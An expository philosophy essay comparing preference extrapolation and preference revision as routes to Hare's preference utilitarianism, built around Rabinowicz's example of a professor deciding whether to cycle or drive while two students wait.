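# Extrapolating and Revising Preferences: Two Ways to Idealise What an Agent Wants

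## What the two methods are for, and the example used throughout

Preference extrapolation and preference revision are two methods for turning a person's differing preferences into a single preference that she can hold whatever position she occupies. They grew out of a dispute in moral philosophy over an argument by R. M. Hare. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare claimed that anyone who reasons correctly with moral words will arrive at preference utilitarianism, the view that one ought to do what best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, each weighted by its strength. Critics found that the argument was missing a step, and both methods are attempts to supply it. Rabinowicz's *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009) compares the two. He and Bertil Strömberg had proposed revision in 1996, while extrapolation is closer to what Hare wrote.

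Rabinowicz uses a small example. A professor has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at the department, without setting a time. The secretary rings her at home to say that the students are waiting. The weather is beautiful, and the professor would much rather cycle to the office than drive. The students dislike waiting and want her there as soon as possible, so they would prefer that she drive.

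Give each preference a number for its strength, with a plus sign if it is for cycling and a minus sign if it is against. The professor's preference is +4, John's is -3 and Mary's is -2. Since she can only cycle or drive, a preference against the one is an equally strong preference for the other. The utilitarian adds them up:

4 - 3 - 2 = -1

The sum is negative, so she ought to drive. Her preference is stronger than either student's but weaker than the two together, and most of what follows depends on that. If John were waiting alone, the sum would be +1 and she ought to cycle. The sum can also go against the majority. If the students' preferences were -2 and -1, they would still outnumber her two to one, but she ought to cycle. The arithmetic assumes that the strengths of different people's preferences fit on one scale. This is contentious, but Hare more or less took it for granted and Rabinowicz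 grants it to him for the sake of the argument.

Adding up three people's preferences settles the matter only for someone who is already a utilitarian. The professor must reach a moral verdict, whether this one or another, by changing only her own preferences, and without first adopting the rule that everybody's preferences count equally. If defensible steps take her from what she now wants to a preference against cycling, the example does not refute Hare's argument. If she still prefers to cycle after those steps, then either one of the steps is wrong or the logic of moral words does not have the consequences he thought it did.

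### Hare's argument and its terms

According to the encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, Hare held that anyone who uses moral concepts consistently and with full awareness of the facts must end up a utilitarian. He wanted no moral intuitions among his premises. Munzer (1984) reports, in the review *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, that Hare thought a philosopher who relies on intuitions can appeal only to feelings. Hare argued from the logic of words like "ought" and from ordinary facts, including what people want and how badly they want it.

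Hare attributed three logical properties to moral judgements. The first is that they are prescriptions, which means they tell someone what to do. As Coetzee (1992) explains in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, whoever accepts that a thing ought to be done thereby accepts "Let it be done", and cannot consistently assent to the first and dissent from the second. Hare also took accepting a prescription to be a form of preferring, and both methods depend on this. When the professor looks for a moral judgement about cycling, she is looking for a special kind of preference, so a change in her preferences can amount to a change in what she thinks she ought to do. Rabinowicz follows Hare here but admits that preferring and accepting a prescription may be distinct states of mind.

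Universalizability makes the preference special. It requires that a moral judgement about one situation hold for every situation with the same universal properties, whoever occupies which role. A universal property is one that a speaker can state without naming any individual. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) quotes a passage from *Moral Thinking* in which Hare says it is a misuse of "ought" to tell someone that he ought to do something while allowing that the corresponding person ought not in a situation identical in all its properties.

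The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with separating "universal" from "general", which earlier writers had conflated. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers fewer cases than "Always tell the truth", but it is just as universal, because neither rule mentions a particular person. So the professor can make a very narrow judgement, for instance that a professor with a bicycle, a fine morning and two impatient students ought to cycle, as long as she doesn't add that the professor has to be her. Whether anyone must accept the requirement that moral judgements be universal is a separate question. Hare grounded the requirement in the meaning of moral words, while Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, grounds it in the nature of agency.

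The remaining property is overridingness, which means that a moral judgement overrides judgements of other kinds, such as aesthetic or prudential ones, when they conflict. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, points out that overridingness plays no significant role in Hare's argument. In the example, though, it means that the professor is looking for a judgement that settles how she travels, without her still having to weigh it against the weather.

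As Hare conceded, none of this binds a person who makes no moral judgements. But the professor wants to make one, so universalizability requires her to consider role-reversed situations as well as the actual situation, s1, in which she must act and occupies her own position. Role-reversed situations are hypothetical situations like the actual one, except that she occupies another person's position, with that person's body, character and desires. In s2 she is as John now is, including his dislike of waiting, and someone else is the professor who wants to cycle. In s3 she is as Mary now is. All three situations have the same universal properties and differ only in who occupies which role.

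| Situation | Position the professor occupies | Her present preference about cycling in it |
|---|---|---|
| s1 (actual) | her own | +4 |
| s2 (role-reversed) | John's | -3 |
| s3 (role-reversed) | Mary's | -2 |

The right-hand column, (+4, -3, -2), is her preference profile, which lists her present preference for or against the action in each situation. The numbers are the same as in the utilitarian sum, but all three now represent one person's preferences. The second and third entries rest on a claim, which Hare defends and others dispute, that anyone who fully knows what she would want in another's place must now want the same thing, equally strongly, for the case in which she is in that place. Coetzee notes that this claim was new in 1981; in his earlier work Hare had held that the logic of the moral concepts alone would lead to utilitarianism.

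### How little universalizability demands

Universalizability alone would not have produced the -3 and the -2. The philosopher J. L. Mackie showed why in 1977, when he distinguished three stages of universalizing that the word "universalizability" tends to cover. Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* explains these stages with the example of a strong man who favours ruthless competition.

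The first stage requires only that one ignore who is who. An ascetic who refuses himself an indulgence must therefore condemn it in others too. The strong man passes this stage because he can endorse the survival of the fittest for everyone, including himself. The professor also passes, since she need only accept that any professor may keep students waiting on a fine morning, and that she would have had no complaint as a student.

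In the second stage, the strong man has to imagine what life would be like for him in the weak man's place, and the professor has to imagine herself waiting at the department. But she still has her own tastes when she imagines this. Suppose she is patient and likes an unexpected half-hour with a book. Then she finds nothing to object to in s2 or s3, and her profile is something like (+4, 0, 0). She gets on her bicycle with a clear conscience, although John and Mary are as annoyed as before.

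She takes on the other person's desires as well only at the third stage, and the -3 and the -2 appear only there. Hare needs this stage, and he explicitly requires that a person who says she ought to do something to another accept its being done to her if she had "in particular the same motivational states".

Hare's own earlier work shows what happens without it. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he imagined that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B can decide to have A locked up. But if B says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle under which C should lock him up too, and he is unlikely to prescribe that. The argument works on most people, but in 1963 Hare allowed one exception, the "fanatic", who is so devoted to an ideal (that debtors deserve a hard time, say) that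 he will disregard his own interests for its sake. The fanatic in *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* is a Nazi willing to prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew. He passes the first stage and, since he keeps his ideals when he changes places, the second. By 1981 Hare treated an ideal as one more preference, counted only according to its strength, so the fanatic must weigh it against the desires he would have as a victim.

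The universalizability test is less decisive than the debtor story suggests. B asks whether he could accept the prescription from the other side, finds that he could not, and drops it. The professor cannot prescribe cycling for every situation without going against something she wants, because she is against it in s2 and s3, where she would be the one waiting. She cannot prescribe driving everywhere either, because she is against it in s1. Used as a veto, the test rejects both options, but she has to take one of them. A uniform judgement has the form (x, x, x), with the same number for each situation. Both (+4, +4, +4) and (-3, -3, -3) satisfy universalizability, so she needs another basis for choosing between them.

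Munzer argues that the problem arises earlier in Hare's argument. Hare accepts that no "ought" follows from an "is". If his stated premises are only facts and the logic of words, and utilitarianism is a substantive moral doctrine, then he must also be relying on an unstated substantive premise. Munzer finds it where Hare moves from proposing effects on people's preferences as *a candidate* for the morally relevant feature of an action to treating them as *the* relevant feature. A believer might instead universalize on whether God can accept the action. That standard names no individual human being, breaks no rule about "ought", and need not give John's impatience any weight.

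Hare has a partial answer. On his view, moral judgements are prescriptive and to have a preference is to accept a prescription, which explains why he works with preferences rather than pleasure or happiness. It does not explain what is wrong with the believer's standard, and Munzer seems right on this point. The objection applies equally to extrapolation and revision, since both start from a profile of preferences and neither offers an argument against someone who thinks that is the wrong place to start.

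### The two methods and the order of the work

The professor has (+4, -3, -2) and needs some (x, x, x). She should cycle if x is positive and drive if it is negative.

Extrapolation applies a preference about one situation to the others, so her +4 about s1, for example, has to be weighed against the -3 she already has about s2. The uniform preference she ends up with depends on the outcome of this weighing.

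Revision replaces the whole profile with the nearest uniform profile, much as a person who has to change her beliefs tries to give up as few of them as possible.

In the debate over Hare, "extrapolated" describes a preference carried from one situation to another. Elsewhere it usually describes what an agent would want if better informed. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), for example, which proposes a goal for a powerful AI, a man who asks for box A counts as wanting box B because the diamond he is after is in B.

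The professor applies either method last. She first forms a preference about each position, then corrects or leaves out any that she has good reason to distrust, and only then makes the remaining preferences uniform. The reverse order would be hard, because many different profiles could have led to a uniform one such as (-1, -1, -1), and nobody could tell from the result whether a cruel or misinformed preference had helped to produce it. The cycling case needs no such correction. Rabinowicz calls the students' preferences perfectly reasonable, and there is nothing suspect about wanting to ride a bicycle in good weather, so (+4, -3, -2) goes into the last step unchanged.

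## Forming preferences about other people's positions

*Moral Thinking* does not name the principle behind the -3 and the -2 in the professor's profile. The philosopher Allan Gibbard called it Conditional Reflection. In Rabinowicz's formulation, it says roughly that anyone who fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case must now have a preference of the same sign and strength about that case.

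The preference the professor would have if she were John is different from her present preference about what should happen if she were John. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, calls a preference that a person would have if things were different a "hypothetical preference", and one that she has now about how things should go if they were different a "conditional preference". The two can conflict. A well-off woman might predict that if she were poor she would spend whatever she had, yet prefer now that she save if she is ever poor. Her views are consistent, because she can disapprove today of what she expects to want then.

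Conditional Reflection closes this gap for anyone with full knowledge. It takes the professor from a prediction to a present preference:

If I were in John's position, I would prefer, with strength 3, that the professor not cycle.

So I now prefer, with strength 3, that if I were in John's position, the professor not cycle.

In general, the step goes from the prediction "if p, I would prefer x" to the present preference "I now prefer that, if p, x", where the condition is part of what is preferred. Hare claims that the professor cannot *know* that the prediction is true, and know what being in John's position would be like, without having the present preference. He does not claim that the prediction alone entails the preference, since it could be true while she knew nothing about John.

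He also doesn't think that imagination informs her about John. She could just as easily imagine experiences that John doesn't have, so she must find out what John wants in the ordinary ways, from the secretary's call, what he tells her, or her own memories of waiting. She then has to bring what she has learned to mind. Rønnow-Rasmussen, following Ingmar Persson, speaks of "representing" John's position rather than having beliefs about it, because a person can have a belief for years without ever thinking of it.

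Once the professor has done this for John and for Mary, she has the full profile, (+4, -3, -2). This has not made her dislike cycling. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of a man who can't stand opera but represents himself in the place of someone who longs to hear *Rigoletto*. If Hare is right, the man now wants *Rigoletto* played in the case where he is that person, but he can still avoid opera houses.

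### Hare's two arguments

Hare's more intuitive argument starts from suffering. He holds that someone who says "I shall be wanting this whipping to stop" is not really thinking what the whipping would be like unless she already wants not to be whipped in that situation. This is plausible because wanting pain to stop seems to be part of being in pain, so someone who pictured the pain without the aversion would have left part of it out. A critic could reply that a person can represent an aversion accurately without having it, as a novelist can describe a character's terror of spiders without feeling it. Still, few people can dwell on their own torture and remain indifferent to it.

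Hare then extends the point, writing that the professor cannot know the extent and quality of others' "sufferings and, in general, motivations and preferences" without acquiring equal motivations about what should happen to her in their place. The extension from suffering to preferences in general needs its own argument. In the original example John is bored and uncomfortable, so the argument from suffering applies to him fairly well. Suppose instead that he is sitting comfortably with a novel, and wants the professor to drive only because he believes that professors should not keep students waiting. His preference still has strength 3, but she has no discomfort to imagine. It seems that she could understand his view perfectly, predict everything he would say in its defence, and still not share it, even for the case in which she is John.

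Hare's conception of preference widens the gap. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no evidence in Hare's later work that he limits desires to felt ones, and reads him as treating desires as dispositions to act. He adds, reasonably, that most desires do not seem to come with any particular sensation. If so, an argument that depends on knowing what a state feels like cannot cover all preferences.

Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses a case of this kind from Philip Pettit and Michael Smith. Socrates has decided to drink the hemlock because he thinks it the only virtuous course. His friends want him not to, and he knows that in their place he would want the same. Pettit and Smith think this knowledge will leave him unmoved, since he also thinks that in their place he would be less alert to what virtue requires. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that they have left out Conditional Reflection. Under that principle, once Socrates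 represents his friends' positions, he actually has the preference against drinking and must weigh it. Hare does not let him appeal to virtue at this stage, where only non-moral facts count. The reply is right about Hare's view, but it defends Conditional Reflection only to those who already accept it, and a reader who finds Socrates' attitude intelligible has some reason not to.

Richard Brandt also observed that one person may take no interest in another's desires if he thinks them irrational. Hare answered by restricting which preferences count, which helps with irrational preferences but not with John, who is comfortable and principled. Gibbard held that whether Conditional Reflection applies to all rational preferences is an empirical question, while Hare insisted that it is analytic, to be settled by what the words mean. Gibbard's view seems more natural in John's case, because the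 obvious way to learn whether people who understand him come to share his preference is to observe such people.

Hare's other argument would cover every preference, felt or not. He suggests that the word "I" is partly prescriptive. On this view, to call someone "I" is partly to express a special concern that his preferences be satisfied. If I think of the person who is about to go to the dentist as myself, I already have an aversion to what he will suffer. The thought "that would be me" would therefore already contain a prescription, which would explain how Hare can get from John's desires to the professor's without deriving a prescription from facts alone, something he thinks impossible.

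Rønnow-Rasmussen makes two objections to this. One relies on Hare's own account of prescribing, on which to prescribe is to tell someone to make something the case. The philosopher John Searle had pointed out that someone who says "If this is good, then …" is not commending anything, although "good" is supposed to be a commending word. Hare agreed, and said that in such sentences the commending is only "in the offing". But "If I were in John's position, I would prefer that she not cycle" is the same sort of sentence, so by Hare's own standard the professor prescribes nothing when she entertains it. Either "I" is prescriptive in some sense that Hare never explained, or it is not prescriptive here.

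The other objection, which Rønnow-Rasmussen credits to Persson, is that even if "I" has a prescriptive element, a speaker seems free to drop it. Hare himself made this move against philosophers who thought that certain descriptive words commit a speaker to an attitude. He argued that a speaker can always keep the description and leave out the evaluation. A professor who used "I" purely descriptively could then truly say that she would hate waiting in John's place, without having any wish about it. This looks decisive against resting the principle on a word. Most people care what happens to them, but switching between the ordinary pronoun and a neutral one would hardly change whether someone cares. Sobel's *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism* likewise rejects the claim that Hare's premises are analytic of "I" as deliberators use it.

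### Conceptual truth or requirement of rationality

Hare regards Conditional Reflection as a conceptual truth, "in the sense of 'know' that moral thinking demands". A professor might claim to know exactly what it would be like to wait as John does, but have no preference about whether anyone should keep her waiting if she were in his position. Hare would say she is mistaken about what she knows. The qualification about "know" makes the principle very hard to refute, since he can answer any apparent counterexample by saying that the person lacks the right sort of knowledge. But a critic can then ask why the professor needs that sort of knowledge, when ordinary knowledge would let her describe John's position correctly in every detail.

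Rabinowicz suggests that the principle might do better as a requirement of rationality, a condition on "ideally self-integrated and self-confident preferrers". He also thinks it needs qualifying, because a person who knows that as a sadist she would want to cause pain does not now want to cause pain in that case. If the principle is a requirement of rationality, the indifferent professor may know everything about John and still be at fault, because she fails to endorse preferences that would be her own. This is easier to believe than Hare's version, but it is a norm, and someone who rejects it makes no mistake about facts or the meanings of words. Hare wanted to rely only on facts and meanings, so he would need a further argument that the professor must satisfy this norm.

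A well-known argument supports a similar principle about beliefs, Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. If a person knows what she would believe in some situation, the principle commits her to believing the same thing now, equally strongly, on the supposition that the situation obtains. According to Rabinowicz, van Fraassen showed in 1984 that anyone who violates this principle is open to a Dutch Book, a set of bets that she accepts as fair when she makes them but that together lose her money whatever happens.

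Such a set of bets could work as follows. The professor thinks there is an even chance that the dean will ring tonight. She knows that if he does, she will end the call 40 per cent confident that her department will get a new post. But her present confidence in the post, supposing that he rings, is 60 per cent. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays €10 if the department gets the post, with a full refund if the dean doesn't ring. She pays €6, which she now considers fair. If the dean rings, her confidence drops to 40 per cent and she sells the ticket back for €4, losing €2. To guarantee his profit, the bookmaker also offers her a €1 bet at even odds that the dean will ring. If he rings, she wins €1 on that bet and is down €1 overall. If he doesn't, she gets her refund but loses the €1 bet, so she is again down €1.

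Her sure loss depends on how likely she thinks the dean is to call. If she gives this probability q, the bookmaker can offer a side bet that wins her 2(1 - q) euros if he calls and costs her 2q euros if he does not. She considers this bet fair, but she ends up 2q euros poorer whether or not he calls. This loss is the €1 above when q = 1/2, and zero when q = 0.

In 1989 Rabinowicz suggested that a similar argument might be available for preferences. Twenty years later he pointed out that it would not help Hare, because the probability that the professor will occupy exactly the position John now occupies is zero. The bookmaker could collect only if she became John. Such an argument might support reflection about situations she could actually get into, such as waiting for a colleague next week, but Hare needs it for s2 and s3. Conditional Reflection could still be a requirement of rationality,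 but the principle about beliefs can't be used to justify it.

### What "the same strength" presupposes

Someone could accept everything so far and still ask why the professor's preference about s2 should be -3 rather than -1. Suppose that one unit on the students' scale is worth k units on hers. The utilitarian sum is then

4 - 3k - 2k = 4 - 5k

With k = 1 this is -1, so she ought to drive, but with any k below 0.8 it is positive, so she ought to cycle. Changing k doesn't change anyone's own preferences, only how the strengths of one person's preferences compare with another's. So by requiring the *same* strength, Conditional Reflection presupposes that k has a correct value and that the professor can know it.

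Hare's account of strength doesn't provide a way to compare different people's desires. In his essay "Wrongness and Harm", he held that when a person has two conflicting desires at the same time, the more intense is the one the person acts on. This ranks desires within a single person, but it cannot rank the professor's wish to cycle against John's wish that she drive, since neither of them has both wishes as original desires and chooses between them. Hare relies on analogy to explain how we know other people's states of mind. Their situations and bodies resemble ours, so their experiences probably do too. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this is reasonable as common sense, and for toothache it surely is. It is less helpful when the professor enjoys an unexpected half-hour with a book and John doesn't, because she then needs to understand an experience that doesn't resemble her own.

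Economists face the same difficulty. They can measure the strength of one person's preferences by the gambles she would accept, but this method doesn't fix the zero or the unit of her scale, so two people's numbers are not yet comparable. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish level comparisons, which concern whether one person is better off than another, from unit comparisons, which concern whether one person's gain is larger than another's. If Donald gives five dollars and a child in a malarial region gets a mosquito net, we can know that his loss is far smaller than the child's expected gain without knowing exactly how well off either of them is. The professor needs unit comparisons, because her sum depends on how much her driving would matter to John, not on how happy he is overall.

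In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed deriving such comparisons from preferences themselves. He used what the literature calls extended preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person with that person's tastes. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. If such preferences extend to gambles, they can determine how strong one person's preference is compared with another's.

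For the professor this might go as follows. Imagine a gamble that puts her in her own position with probability p and in John's with probability 1 - p, and ask whether she would want the professor in it to cycle. If her preferences are +4 and -3, she is indifferent when

4p = 3(1 - p), that is, when p = 3/7

In reverse, if she finds that she is indifferent at 3/7, her extended preferences make John's preference three-quarters as strong as hers.

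It isn't obvious that anyone can have such preferences. C. C. W. Taylor objected to Hare in 1965 that nothing would count as Smith's being Napoleon, so Smith has nothing to imagine. Hare replied that "I", unlike a proper name, brings no essential properties with it, so "if I were Napoleon" can make sense where "if Smith were Napoleon" does not. Greaves and Lederman defend extended preferences in a similar way. In an example they take from David Lewis, a madman called Heimson believes that he himself is Hume, though he may know that Heimson is not Hume. People's beliefs about who they are can evidently differ from their beliefs about what the world contains, and Greaves and Lederman argue that the same is true of preferences. In their model, a preference ranks "centred worlds", each consisting of a possible world and an individual in it. Makena ranks a world centred on herself, eating meat,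 above one centred on Laurence, eating fish. She doesn't have to pretend to have forgotten who she is, because people can have preferences about things they know to be false, as when a sick woman prefers to be well.

This shows that the professor can have a preference about being John, but not that she must have one or that its strength must be 3. Suppose her extended preferences made her indifferent at p = 1/4 instead. John's preference would then count for only 4/3. With Mary's still at 2, the sum would be 4 - 4/3 - 2 = 2/3, so she ought to cycle. If her extended preferences determine the strength of John's preference, she cannot use Conditional Reflection to show that she has got that strength wrong. If there is an independent fact about its strength, she needs some other way to find it out.

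Harsanyi's answer was that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. The professor and John would then agree on p, and it would not matter whose ranking she used. Greaves and Lederman reject this, at least if people need only be informed and rational in the usual modest sense. An example in Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* suggests why. Paul, a struggling artist, would rather stay poor with an artist's values than become a rich banker with a banker's values. On a scale from 0 for the worst life he can consider to 1 for the best, he gives the banker's life 0.3. If he went to business school and came to care about competing in high finance, he might give the same life 1. Voorhoeve stipulates that Paul would have these preferences after ideal deliberation with full information, so neither figure need rest on an error. He calls preferences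 "limited" when they compare situations while the person's tastes and values stay fixed, whereas extended preferences also cover what to value. Conditional Reflection may settle what Paul should want for himself as a banker with a banker's values, but it does not settle how much that should count relative to what he wants as an artist.

Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences are coherent but a poor foundation for comparing people's well-being. Anyone who bases such comparisons on them must accept one of three results: comparisons that fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives; massive incomparability, with no fact about who gains more in a great many cases; or what Greaves and Lederman call a deeply unattractive holism, in which the link between what people prefer and what is better for them lacks a proper ground.

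Their target is a theory of well-being, and Hare needs only strengths of preference, so the trilemma does not refute him. They also do not doubt that some comparisons between people are true, and Elstein thinks that a utilitarianism like Hare's can meet the difficulty. But if preferences alone cannot determine the comparison, something else must, such as similarities between brains or a view about what makes a life go well. Hare could accept similarities between brains because they are facts, though he would have to show that they measure what he means by strength. He would find it harder to accept a view about what makes a life go well, because that is a value judgement.

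## Which preferences to correct or leave out first

Suppose the professor can compare her own preference with the students' on a common scale. Conditional Reflection then requires her to adopt each student's preference at full strength, even if it comes from a mistake or from cruelty. Neither extrapolation nor revision would remove such a preference afterwards, so she has to decide first whether to include each preference unchanged.

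### Mistaken and irrational preferences

Elstein thinks the principle is false as Hare states it in *Moral Thinking*. In one of his counterexamples, a man knows that if he believed crisps were healthy, he would want to eat a lot of them. It doesn't follow that he now wants to eat a lot of crisps in the event that he comes to believe this. In another, the man knows that if he were a heroin addict with no wish to quit, he would want heroin. He can know this and still want something else for that case, such as medical treatment. Hare's argument from suffering does not help here, because it is easy to picture wanting crisps for a bad reason without actually wanting them.

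A utilitarian who counts such preferences anyway gets odd results. Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, describes a man in London who wants to go to Oxford but gets on a non-stop train to Swansea. A friend on the platform knows where the train is going. If a preference is just a disposition to act, the man's strongest preference is to board this train, so a friend who wants to satisfy his preferences has no reason to stop him. Lebon therefore distinguishes the preferences people's behaviour reveals from those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned properly, and he thinks the case for satisfying the informed ones is much stronger.

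A preference can be mistaken in this way even when it is for something wanted for its own sake. The man on the train was mistaken about a means, since he never wanted to see Swansea. But Lebon also describes a collector who admires Rembrandts and wants a painting that is coming up for auction, which is a fake. He wants it for its own sake, not as an investment or a status symbol, yet he would stop wanting it if he knew who had painted it.

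Elstein responds by restricting Conditional Reflection. The professor should presume that what she would want in Mary's position is in the interests she would have there, and defer to it. She may give up this presumption only if she has a positive reason to think that the preference is not in those interests, such as a false belief or a failure of reasoning. The mere fact that Mary's preferences differ from her own is not such a reason. Where the presumption fails, she uses whatever she knows and Mary doesn't to form the preference that Mary's interests support, rather than leaving a blank in her profile.

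In Elstein's ice-cream case, the professor corrects a preference using her present knowledge but not her present tastes. Suppose she prefers chocolate to strawberry. She considers a situation in which she prefers strawberry but has mixed up the two tubs, so she would ask for the one that contains chocolate. If she simply reflected that preference, she would now want to get chocolate in that situation, which happens to match her present taste. But because she knows about the mix-up, she should want to get strawberry in that situation, since that is what she would enjoy there.

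Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, warns against a move that looks very similar. He argues that if people could always keep their own knowledge when they imagine being in someone else's position, moral thinking could give no plausible advice about how to treat the ignorant. Elstein's correction avoids this problem because the professor is still wrong about the tubs in the situation she considers, and only her present preference *about* that situation draws on what she knows now. The distinction matters because a false belief is one of the universal properties that the situations must share.

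Hare had once held a similar view. In a 1976 article he wrote that his theory dealt with the desires people would have if they were "fully informed and unconfused", rather than the ones they have now, and Elstein finds the same restriction in a 1979 article. *Moral Thinking*, published two years later, states Conditional Reflection without this restriction, and Elstein can find no reason for the omission. Lebon nevertheless interprets Hare as holding that all preferences should withstand exposure to logic and the facts.

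With the restriction restored, the argument leads to a somewhat different utilitarianism, which adjusts everyone's preferences for limits of knowledge and rationality and then weighs them equally. Elstein finds this view more attractive and thinks the argument for it is no weaker, since people seldom have positive reason to suspect that someone's preferences and interests diverge.

The willing addict's desire is harder to correct than that of the man who eats crisps for his health, because the addict may have no false beliefs about heroin. Lebon discusses a kleptomaniac who steals but doesn't think he should. In his case, one could go by what he thinks best and ignore what he does. Lebon doubts that this works in general, because people's judgements about what is best change with their moods. The same man may sincerely rank good food above everything when hungry and knowledge above everything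 when contemplative, and it would be arbitrary to call either his normal frame of mind. This approach wouldn't help with the willing addict anyway, because he approves of his own desire. To call that desire irrational, Elstein needs a standard beyond false beliefs and inner conflict. He can't just say that heroin is bad for the man, since Hare wanted to keep that sort of value judgement out of his premises.

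### What a better-informed person would want

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a standard that uses no value judgements, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings to mind information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it dies out. The person must consider "all available relevant information" (Velleman 1988), and Brandt defines availability and relevance separately. Donald Hubin describes a woman who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Her desire might well fade if she dwelt on the fact that she no longer wants the water.

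Whether the addict's desire would fade depends on his psychological makeup. He might go over the facts about heroin every morning for a year and still want it as much as ever, and Brandt would then have to call his desire rational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. That seems right, although a utilitarian who cares about people's well-being may be satisfied with a test of whether desires are healthy.

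Daskal doesn't object to the test itself but worries about combining it with Conditional Reflection. The two do fit together badly. Hare argued that nobody can fully represent John's boredom without acquiring an aversion to it. But John doesn't have the preference he would have after cognitive psychotherapy, so the professor won't find it by representing his position, however thoroughly.

Other philosophers ask what a person would want if she had full information about her options, including what it would be like to live with each of them. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends this approach against a challenge from David Enoch. Enoch asks why we should improve a person's desires before consulting them if those desires make things good for her. He says it makes sense to put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the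 watch's reading determined the time, we wouldn't have that reason to improve the watch.

Sobel answers with another ice-cream example. Someone who wants to find out which flavour she likes best may cleanse her palate between spoonfuls and vary the order of the tubs. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and nobody needs to know in advance which one she ought to like best. In the same way, information gives a person an accurate impression of what she is choosing. Without it, Sobel argues, she in a sense desires the option as she falsely imagines it rather than as it is. This is a good reply to Enoch, and it also explains how the professor can correct a preference of Mary's without deciding what is good for Mary.

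Sobel adds that a test loses this justification to the extent that it cannot accurately forecast every option. He had argued in the 1990s that no test could, and several other critics, including Velleman, had made similar arguments. One of his examples is the first kiss. Nobody can learn from experience what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because only one kiss can be her first. It is therefore doubtful that any one person could know all the options from the inside and rank them.

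Carlsmith raises a related problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, which is that the order in which a person takes in the information may affect the values she ends up with. Two people who eventually take in everything may still end up with different values if one reads a certain novel or has a certain experience early on and the other comes to it last. Several fully informed versions of Mary could then disagree about cycling, and the professor would not know which number to enter. It would be strange to choose the version most like the actual Mary, because the point of asking an informed Mary was that the actual one may be wrong.

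Even if there were only one informed self, it is unclear why the actual person should defer to it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors and cannot explain the appeal in terms his present self would understand. Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree with this self if he were enhanced in the same way. But brainwashed people may also endorse their brainwashing afterwards, so such agreement proves little. He comes to think that hypothetical selves have authority over a person only if the person chooses to grant it.

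These objections are stronger against a theory that defines a person's good by full information than against Elstein's restriction, which only requires the professor to act on particular errors she has reason to suspect. Carlsmith also thinks the easy cases are those where someone's aim is clear and only her facts are wrong. The objections matter for the willing addict and for anyone else whose values might change with experience.

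### Malicious preferences

A sadist need not have any false beliefs either. Suppose the caretaker at the department enjoys watching students grow anxious, and wants the professor to cycle, with strength 2, so that they will have to wait longer. His position adds a fourth number to the profile, and the sum becomes

4 - 3 - 2 + 2 = +1

So the professor ought to cycle. Elstein collects several replies Hare made to cases like this, including that a sadist's preference is very unlikely to be stronger than his victims' preferences, and that gratifying it has bad side effects. The point about strength doesn't help here because the caretaker's preference, though much weaker than the students' two preferences combined, only has to tip the balance.

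Hare also suggested that the sadist might be cured or find a substitute pleasure, and that he might lose the desire if he were more rational and better informed. Elstein develops this last idea. He suspects that people resist counting a sadist's desire largely because they do not think satisfying it is in the sadist's own interests. If the professor imagines herself as the caretaker, she wants to be treated in that case, as she would if she imagined herself addicted to heroin. A preference for treatment has no bearing on whether she cycles, so the caretaker's number becomes 0 and the sum is -1 again.

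This depends on there being a treatment. Elstein sees no good grounds for excluding the preferences of an incurable sadist. He thinks we would sympathise with such a person and not find it absurd for society to take his interests into account. That is easy to accept if it means finding him a harmless outlet, but harder if his pleasure in the students' discomfort is what makes it right to keep them waiting.

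### Preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced the term "external preferences" for preferences that are not about one's own life. They need not be malicious. Suppose the professor's husband is abroad and will never hear about this morning, but would like her to have her ride. If his preference has strength 2, it affects the sum as much as the caretaker's does, and the professor's enjoyment counts for more because somebody is fond of her. Harsanyi objected that preference utilitarianism would therefore give more weight to people with many friends than to people with few, although it is supposed to treat everyone equally.

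Hare at first replied that his theory gave him no good rationale for leaving out external preferences. Gibbard and Elstein think it does, because Conditional Reflection fails for external preferences. Elstein gives the example of a woman who would want Venice to survive if she cared deeply about it. She can know exactly what it would be like to care this way and still not want Venice to last as long as possible in the case where she does care. To make the intuition clearer, Elstein supposes that she would never find out what happened to the city. He thinks people adopt the preferences they would have in another position because they adopt the interests they would have there, so they have no reason to adopt preferences that have no bearing on those interests.

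Hare seemed willing to accept this qualification, though he preferred to deal with external preferences in some other way. Elstein replies that Hare has no choice, because if the unrestricted principle is false and the restricted one is true, the argument excludes external preferences.

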